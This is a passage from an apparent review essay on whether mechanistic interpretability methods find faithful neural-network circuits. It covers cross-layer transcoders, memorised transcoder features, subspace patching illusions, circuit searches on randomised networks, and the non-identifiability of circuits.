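The searches above keep or cut parts of the original network. Another approach trains a substitute for some of those parts and looks for circuits in the substitute. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a substitute that imitates the input-output behaviour of one MLP layer. A transcoder consists of many units called features, each with an encoder, which determines from the layer's input how active the feature is, and a decoder, a vector that the feature adds to the predicted output. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises having many features active at once, to make the result easier to read. Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder gives a replacement model.

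The same feature often shows up in several consecutive layers, which makes the circuits large. Researchers at Anthropic therefore proposed cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the input of one layer and has a separate decoder for that layer and each later one. A feature can then contribute to many layers while counting as active only once.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this design can hide steps of a computation. A longer post with the same title on the forum LessWrong gives the details. The researchers wrote by hand the weights of a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers. The first computes

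$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and the same goes for $g$ and $h$ if $c$ and $d$ differ.

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

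The second layer therefore depends on the results of the first. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available for each layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features. Four of them each respond to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true", and their decoders write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each activate when a particular pair of inputs is equal. Read as a circuit, this is a lookup table that goes straight from the inputs to $i$. But the original network no longer computes the answer when the connection between its two layers is cut, so the circuit is an artefact. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

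The researchers blame the sparsity penalty. For the first input in the table, a replacement with one feature per neuron has three active features ($e$, $g$ and $i$), while a lookup table has only one. Some versions of the penalty also include decoder size, but this makes little difference because they join all of a feature's decoders into a single vector and use its length. If a feature has a decoder of length 1 for each of $N$ layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{N}$. For the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, that is about 3.5, compared with a total of 12 if each layer had a separate feature.

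This explains why training can favour a shortcut, but probably not everything about the toy result. The replacement with one feature per neuron has an average of 1.25 active features over the 16 inputs. A table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one pair differs would average 0.75, so the penalty does favour a shortcut. But the trained transcoder averaged about 2, more than either, so how the training went must also have mattered.

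In language models the evidence is indirect. When both kinds of transcoder were trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. This fits the theory, but a cross-layer transcoder working as intended might show a similar pattern, since it is meant to represent a lasting feature once, at the start. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, almost all of the contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, whereas the per-layer transcoders spread it evenly. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different groups, so differences in training may explain some of the contrast.

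The most specific example is the MIT software licence, where Gemma continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". According to the per-layer transcoders, two groups of features combine to produce this word. One favours words related to selling, and the other favours present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them negatively changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. They found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose circuit suggested that Gemma had memorised the text. The steering experiment is decent evidence that the intermediate step exists. But the researchers concede that, without a known mechanism, the cross-layer account could still be correct, with the per-layer transcoders adding structure that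 isn't there.

They suggest penalising the decoder for each layer separately, which would remove the discount for writing to many layers, but they have not tried it. A commenter on the post tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. If that result holds up, the discount may matter less in practice than it does in theory.

### A memorised data point

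A per-layer transcoder has to match the model's signals after every MLP layer, which leaves it less room for a shortcut. It can still learn a different computation from the model's within a single layer, as Olah (2025) shows in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic.

The network to imitate takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons for each: $|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input appear again and again in the training data, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now acquired an extra feature that recognises $p$ and writes $p$ to the output:

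$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the repeated input gives $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature outputs exactly $p$, the right answer. This takes one active feature, whereas the real mechanism needs three. However, the original network treats $p$ like any other input. Memorising $p$ improves the training objective only if $p is common in the training data and the penalty on active features is strong enough. Olah found that the product of repetition rate and penalty strength determined whether such features appeared. The effect was already visible at a repetition rate of 5%.

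The two computations respond differently to a small change in the input. If the first coordinate of $p$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the true output begins 1.1, 1, 1. If no other feature is active, the transcoder's output begins 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, because the memorised feature ties the three coordinates together. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes with each input. This removed the memorised feature, though it left some of the others slightly distorted. A transcoder could still lower the penalty without learning the true computation, by using barely active features with large gradients. Olah asks readers to treat all of this with low confidence, as they would preliminary results at a lab meeting.

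### Subspace patching

Optimisation can also mislead when the original network stays in place with all its weights. Researchers often want to know where in a component's signal a piece of information is. They look for a direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) in the component's activations and patch only along it. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v .$$

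Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction $v$ for which the patch changes the model's output in the intended way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a direction can change the output through a normally dormant pathway.

Their smallest example has three hidden values, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output $2h_2 + h_3$. The network copies its input to the output through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but isn't used in the output, and $h_2$ is used but is always 0. We now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$.

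| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch leaves $h_3$, which carries the information, unchanged. The output still changes to exactly what it would be for input 5, as if the direction carried the information. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from $h_1$ and writes part of it into $h_2$, which is never active in the intact network.

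Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLP layers, because many directions among a layer's neurons have no effect on its output and can serve as $h_1$. In GPT-2 small, they used DAS to look for information about the order of the two names in IOI prompts, and found a direction in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the published circuit. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. This mismatch is suspicious but doesn't prove that the direction is an artefact. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction elsewhere in the model also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place, and Makelov and colleagues confirmed that direction with further experiments on the mechanism.

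Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They object mainly to the test that Makelov and colleagues use to detect one. The test splits $v$ into a part that the next weights map to zero and a remainder, then patches along the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, $v$ counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the test to $h_3$ in the toy network, which everyone agrees is a genuine direction. It splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along the second vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. This loses 80% of the effect, so the test classes $h_3$ as illusory.

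The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 2.6, so it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. But this result depends on whether each part is first rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code does this, and they expect it to make the problem worse. In this network, rescaling makes the problem disappear. Only one direction affects the output here, so patching along it at full length always gives 5, whichever direction one started from, and both directions pass the test. With or without rescaling, the test fails to distinguish the two directions in the toy network. In a real MLP layer, many directions affect the output, so the test may still be informative there.

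Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2 small. They measure success by how often a patch changes the model's answer to the one the hypothesis predicts. For the directions in MLP layers, this happened between 0.0% and 4.2% of the time, which they regard as finding nothing. In their own work on another model, the figure was around 85%. The low success rate is compatible with the 46.7% reduction in logit difference, because a reduction of that size will usually leave the right name ahead. DAS seems to have found a direction with a real but modest effect on the output, which makes it a weaker example than the toy network suggests.

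The two groups agree on the arithmetic but interpret it differently. One can also describe the toy network as computing $x - x + x$, where two copies of the input cancel and the third reaches the output. On this view the patch blocks one of the cancelling copies, and Wu and colleagues think this reveals something about the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the description but find it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Makelov and colleagues' reading seems the better account of what the intact toy network computes, because $h_2$ is 0 on every input and the cancelling copies appear only after a change of axes. The question is still open for GPT-2 small. In the meantime, some researchers take precautions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), for example, chooses its subspaces without optimising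 the effect of patching, and patches the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely.

### How far do these results carry over?

The transcoder results apply only indirectly to methods such as ACDC, EAP or MechRL. A transcoder has new weights, so training can invent a feature like Olah's that has no counterpart in the model. A subgraph search can't invent features, but it can leave out part of the mechanism, as ACDC did with the two heads, or include parts that play no role. It might also activate a dormant pathway, because ablation gives a circuit's components mixed inputs that may never occur in the intact model. Subspace patching is much freer to activate such a pathway, since DAS can choose any direction, whereas a subgraph search can only switch whole edges.

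Size also matters, because a lookup table is practical for a network with 16 possible inputs but may be infeasible for a language model that has to handle almost any text. Gupta and colleagues' networks each perform a single task, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

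Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their networks will also fail to give faithful results on the largest language models. ACDC's results give reason to doubt this. With resampling, it failed to recover a 15-edge mechanism in one of the compiled programs, but it agreed fairly well with the circuits found by hand in much larger models. A method may fail on a constructed network because of a peculiarity of that network, such as its constants or its tiny gradients.

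There is also some early evidence of artefacts in subgraphs of networks that nobody designed. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with mostly zero weights and pruned them to obtain small circuits for narrow tasks. It reproduces the main results but also finds signs that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. The model's mechanism is not known, so that conclusion has to rest on indirect tests.

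## Can a search find a circuit in a network that lacks the behaviour?

Researchers can test for artefacts indirectly, without knowing the real mechanism, by running the search on a network that doesn't show the behaviour, such as one with random weights. This network has no mechanism for the behaviour, so any circuit that scores well in it must be an artefact. If the search finds one, it might also return artefacts from a trained network.

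### Networks hidden in random weights

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues set the 69 million weights of Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier, at random and never changed them. Their algorithm gives each weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, including those of unused weights, to improve the classification. The final selection kept 20.6 million weights, or 30%. Using only these, the network correctly classified 73.3% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. ResNet-34, a network of 21.8 million weights trained in the usual way, has the same accuracy.

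Choosing which connections to keep can build a computation, because a unit's input is the sum of what the remaining connections carry. Suppose a unit should receive 0.8 times some signal, and five connections carry that signal to it with random weights of 0.9, −0.4, 0.6, −0.7 and 0.3. No single weight is 0.8, but keeping only the first, second and fifth connections gives 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.8. Five connections have 32 subsets and twenty have over a million, so with enough connections some subset will come close to almost any desired weight.

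Ramanujan and colleagues make a similar argument about whole networks. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork happens to match the accuracy of a trained network. The probability that none of $S$ subnetworks does so is roughly

$$(1-q)^S .$$

If $q$ is one in a billion and $S$ is ten billion, this is about 0.00005. Widening a network increases $S$ very quickly. In smaller experiments, accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible masks is largest. Wider networks also did better with the same number of kept weights. The 73.3% accuracy required the random weights in each layer to have the same size and differ only in sign. With weights drawn from a bell curve, accuracy fell to 67.95%.

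Masks can do something similar for language. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, applied different masks to one random weight matrix to produce the layers of a translation model. The model scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two benchmarks using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With pretrained embeddings (the vectors that represent words), it scored 34.14 and 25.24, which is 98% and 92% of the trained models' scores. Some of that performance therefore came from the embeddings' training.

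### Masks over weights and masks over edges

A circuit search usually chooses among far fewer parts.

| What the mask covers | Parts to keep or remove | Possible masks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | About $10^{20{,}800{,}000}$ |
| Edges of GPT-2 small | 32,491 | About $10^{9{,}781}$ |
| Heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small | 156 | About $10^{47}$ |

It is much harder to assemble a new computation by masking edges than by masking weights, though the number of possible circuits is still enormous. Masking weights can change what a unit computes, while masking edges leaves the inside of every head as it is and only changes which signals reach it. If a head's random weights don't make it attend to repeated names, removing some of its inputs is unlikely to change that.

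Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tested a mask of intermediate fineness in the original version of Subnetwork Probing, described in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. The mask has about 55,000 entries and covers the neurons of BERT, a language model from Google. They trained a small classifier on the task together with the mask. As controls, they reset either BERT's layers alone or both its layers and word embeddings to random values.

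| Task (score out of 100) | Pretrained | Layers reset | Layers and embeddings reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of each word | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical structure of the sentence | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The gap is large for grammatical structure and small for parts of speech, which a classifier can often guess from the word alone. The scores on the reset networks come partly from the classifier, which is trained as well as the mask.

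Cao and colleagues also varied the fineness of the mask on the pretrained model, from one entry per weight to one per matrix. Even the coarsest mask, with 72 entries for BERT's 72 matrices, did well on the first two tasks. A coarse mask can therefore reveal an ability that the model already has, while leaving little room to create one. Testing the same range of masks on the reset models would have checked directly whether coarse masks leave little room to create an ability, but Cao and colleagues did not do this.

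### Searching a reset network for induction

Conmy and colleagues carried out this kind of control for circuits, using induction as the behaviour. In induction, if token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model predicts B the next time A appears. For example, a model that has read "Vernon Dursley" continues "Petunia Durs" with "ley". Their model had two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP layers and 305 edges. They ran it on 40 passages of 300 tokens and scored only the predictions where a repeated B was due.

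To make the reset network, they permuted the head dimension of the query, key and value matrices in each layer. The matrices still contain the same numbers, and the signals have about the same average size as before, but the parts no longer fit together and the network no longer performs induction. Conmy and colleagues then ran three methods on both networks: ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning), which ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the top $k$. On the reset network, the quantity to minimise was

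$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{trained}} \,\|\, q_{\text{reset circuit}}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the output of the original model with nothing ablated. The searches were thus looking in the broken network for a circuit that does what the intact network does.

All three methods reached a significantly lower divergence on the trained network than on the reset network, so they respond to the trained network's ability to perform induction. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing with zero ablation could also optimise the reset network, and Subnetwork Probing with resampling could do so to some extent. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

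No component of the reset network performs induction, so every component that a search keeps there is a false one. Because the search applies the same criterion to the trained network, it may keep some components that perform induction and others that lower the divergence for unrelated reasons, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The experiment doesn't show how many false components to expect in the trained network, where a search might return the true circuit with a few false components added, or mostly false components.

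It is also unclear whether the circuits in the reset network imitated induction at all. Conmy and colleagues permuted only the attention matrices, which leaves the direct route from the input embedding to the output intact. That route can predict common word pairs without the heads. The scrambled heads probably add noise to its predictions, so a search could lower the divergence by removing the noisiest heads. If so, the result is less alarming than a fake induction circuit would be, but it still shows that a circuit can improve its KL divergence without performing the behaviour researchers want to explain.

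HISP fails by fitting the reset network, although it ranks the components instead of adjusting them jointly. Fitting such a network therefore doesn't seem to require strong optimisation. ACDC does better, but this is weaker evidence for its circuits than it looks. A search that picked edges at random would also fail to fit the reset network, and the circuits it found would not be trustworthy.

### A test against many randomised networks

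*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test for neural networks based on this comparison. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so some regions appeared to respond.

1. Run the method on the trained network and calculate a number $T_{\text{obs}}$ for how well the resulting explanation fits.
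2. Make $B$ randomised networks with the same architecture.
3. Run the same method on each of them and calculate the same number, $T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}$.
4. Count how often a randomised network does at least as well as the trained one, and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\,\}}{B+1}.$$

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match or beat the trained one, $\hat p = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

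*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's internal signals. Each of its experiments used 100 randomised networks.

| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer far better | No layer distinguishable |
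| Part of speech | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers better, with much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Embeddings about 100 standard deviations better | Final layers about 25 standard deviations better |

In the third experiment, much of the apparent success comes from the embeddings. A probe on Pythia's embeddings alone explains about 45% of the variation in the coordinates ($R^2 \approx 0.45$), and $R^2$ only drops to about 0.38 after the embeddings pass through randomised layers. A probe on a late layer would therefore do much better than guessing even if the layers had learned nothing about geography. The trained layers do add something, and the comparison with randomised networks measures how much.

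If $T$ measures how well a circuit reproduces the output of the network it came from, a high value in a randomised network is not evidence of an artefact, because the circuit may correctly describe how that network computes its output. A test for artefacts must instead measure how well the circuit reproduces the trained network's behaviour, as in Conmy and colleagues' experiment. The circuits being compared must also be similar in size, since a circuit containing every edge reproduces its own network perfectly.

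The search has to run again on every randomised network, so the amount of computation depends on the search method. Going by Khadka's counts for ACDC, a test with 20 randomised networks would take about 68,000 to 398,000 more runs of the model. With EAP, it would take perhaps a hundred.

Tests like this still seem to be rare for circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of toy models in which Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks. For language models, researchers more often use a different control. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares its circuits with random edges of the same trained model.

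### Fitting any algorithm to a random network

Some researchers start from an algorithm and look for it inside the network, an approach called causal abstraction. They search for a map from the network's signals to the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable has the same effect in both. DAS, the subspace method that Makelov and colleagues criticised, is one way to find such a map. It uses linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

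Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough stages to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
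- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if a hidden state identifies its input, a flexible enough map can use it to compute the values of the algorithm's variables. Since every output is reachable, the map can also supply a state that produces whatever output the algorithm would give. The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

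In practice, useful maps were quite easy to learn. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for IOI on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. For "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is "Juana". Replacing the variable's value with the one from an ABAB prompt should change the answer to "Kristi". They measured success by how often the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicts, using examples that the map had not been trained on.

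With a non-linear map, the success rate was essentially perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, including two sizes, 31 and 70 million parameters, that fail to learn the task even when fully trained. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their success tracked the model's accuracy. In a separate experiment on a small MLP with a yes-or-no output, the most flexible map exceeded 80% with random weights. However, a deliberately odd algorithm, which copies the first input before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

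ACDC, EAP and MechRL have no map to train, so the theorem does not apply to them. But the results follow the same pattern as those for the masks, in that more flexible explanations depend less on what the network learned. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem only by assuming that networks encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

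### What passing or failing means

If a search does much better on the trained network than on randomised ones, its score reflects something the network learned, but the circuit may still be wrong. ACDC's circuit for the toy network with two interchangeable heads left out one of them, and comparing it with a randomised network would not reveal the omission. The test would also miss surplus components, as long as the circuit as a whole scored better than those found in randomised networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar".

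Failing the test is not conclusive either, because a search that can build something in a random network may still find the real mechanism in a trained one, which already contains a solution. Cao and colleagues found some evidence of this. In the reset model, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers. In the pretrained model, they were concentrated in particular layers, which were lower for parts of speech than for grammatical structure, in agreement with earlier research. The search seems to have found different things in the two models, even where the scores were close.

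The result also depends on how much of the network the researcher resets. The mask and classifier scored 68.1 on recognising names with only BERT's layers reset, and 30.8 with the embeddings reset as well. Resetting only the layers tests whether they contribute anything beyond the embeddings, while resetting everything tests whether the method needs a trained network at all.

Drawing completely new weights can make the test too easy to pass, because it may change the size of the signals so much that a search fails for reasons unrelated to the missing mechanism. Permuting the trained weights avoids this, but it can leave useful parts intact, such as the direct route in Conmy and colleagues' model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests partially trained networks. For IOI, one could use Pythia-410M from shortly before step 3,000, when it has learned a good deal about language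 but can't yet do the task. Finding an IOI circuit there would be stronger evidence against the search method than finding one in a network with random weights.

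## Can several different circuits all score well?

Unlike a randomised network, a trained network has a mechanism to find. But many of its subgraphs may reproduce the output equally well, and then a high score gives no reason to prefer the real mechanism over the others. This problem is called non-identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standard researchers use.

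Conmy and colleagues' toy network is a small example. Two heads with outputs $x$ and $y$ feed an MLP layer that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$. The table gives the output for each choice of heads under zero ablation.

| Heads kept | Prompt where both heads output 1 | Prompt where only the first outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

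On the prompt where both heads output 1, three of the four possible circuits score perfectly. ACDC returns the second head alone because it happens to test the first head first. In the opposite order, it would return the first head alone. Either single-head circuit is faithful but incomplete, since both heads output 1 in the intact network. Adding prompts where only one head outputs 1 would help, since each rules out the circuit containing only the other head. But if both heads output 1 on every prompt that brings out the behaviour, no choice of such prompts can separate the three circuits.

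### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network is small enough that they could test every subgraph by running it alone, with everything else deleted. They called a subgraph perfect if it always gave the same answer as the full network. They also looked for three other ways an explanation might fail to be unique.

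| What might not be unique | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Run every subgraph alone | 85 perfect circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Label its neurons as logic gates in every way that fits their activations | About 536 interpretations per circuit |
| The algorithm | Look for two different XOR algorithms in the network | Both fit perfectly |
| The location of an algorithm | Match its steps to every possible group of neurons | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

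A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the neuron computes OR. If only activations above 1.5 count, it computes AND. Either label may be acceptable as long as the labels of later neurons are consistent with it.

More than one algorithm can also fit the same network. For example, a network can compute XOR as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement. An algorithm fitted perfectly if changing any of its intermediate values had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. Two algorithms passed this test in the same network, even though it is stricter than comparing outputs.

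As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithm and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are too low, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity, at least up to four gates. Language models may also be less ambiguous for this reason, since they have to fit many tasks into the same components.

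However, the counts probably exaggerate how many meaningfully different circuits there are. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit produces another subgraph that counts as perfect. XOR is also fairly easy to match by accident, because four input combinations and a yes-or-no answer allow only 16 possible tables of answers. A low KL divergence over many prompts and thousands of possible tokens is much harder to achieve.

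But a language model has far more subgraphs. Méloux and colleagues also found the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't settle which one was right in their experiments. It would give the wrong answer for the toy network with two heads, because the real mechanism includes both heads and a circuit that leaves one out is smaller.

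### Backup heads and negative heads

GPT-2 small also has redundant parts. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers in the IOI circuit, backup heads took over most of their work. The backup heads do much of this work only once the name movers are disabled, whereas both heads in the toy network are always active. A search that removes the name movers could find a circuit in which backup heads copy the name. That circuit would score well, but it would describe how the model does the task with its name movers removed.

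Searches over whole heads are probably more exposed to this than ACDC, which starts by cutting single edges into the output. When ACDC cuts the edge from a name mover to the output, later heads still receive the name mover's usual signal, so they shouldn't begin to compensate.

Larger models also have parallel routes. Dutta and colleagues found that when Meta's Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer to the residual stream at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text (cited in Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*).

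The negative name movers create the opposite difficulty. They belong to the published circuit, but they push the output away from the right name, so removing them can raise the score. Suppose the name movers add 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1.5. The full model then has a difference of 3.5, and a circuit without the negative heads has 5, so a search that maximises the logit difference will select the incomplete circuit. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with this objective, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. Some small circuits they found by optimising the logit difference had values above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

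With KL divergence as its metric, ACDC kept the negative heads only at very low thresholds, although the metric penalises overshooting as well as undershooting and so ought to preserve them. At $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC returned nine heads, all from the published circuit but none negative. At $\tau = 0.00398$, it recovered negative name movers, but the circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. Those extra heads may be unnecessary, or the published circuit may be incomplete.

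### How much do discovered circuits vary?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how circuits from EAP and its variants change with the prompts and the settings. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. They compared two sets of edges, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard index:

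$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, the index is $72/128 \approx 0.56$. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| How the prompts changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
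|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same prompts, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. A resampled set contains on average only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, so it is effectively a smaller sample, which may explain part of the gap. The averages also cover different tasks, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

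Some of the variation comes from the model itself. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge on each prompt and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the search still has to keep or drop each edge, so a small error in the estimate can change the decision for any edge near the cut-off.

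Changing a method's settings can also produce a different circuit with a similar error. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges. Another version, with a different form of ablation and a different way of combining the scores, returned 10. The Jaccard index was 0.086, which means the two circuits shared three edges. Their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20.

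That is the study's clearest example of very different circuits with almost the same score. On IOI and subject–verb agreement, the same model's circuits had errors between 0.69 and 0.82, so they matched its answers less than a third of the time. Disagreement between such poor circuits shows that the search is unreliable, but it doesn't show whether several good circuits exist. Even for greater-than, it would help to know the error of an empty circuit, because very different circuits could have similar errors if none contributed much.

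### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in what they do. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sequences of random words. Each sequence contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The correct next word is the target. The corrupted version replaces the repeated words, so the model has no pattern to copy.

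The task is the same in all five conditions. In four of them, the words come from a single frequency band, from rare to very common in the models' training data. The fifth, a control, mixes the bands. The researchers ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits. For each model, they took the edges that appeared in all five conditions (the universal core), added edges specific to one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others.

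| Model | Jaccard, same condition | Jaccard, different conditions | Accuracy gain, same condition | Accuracy gain, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

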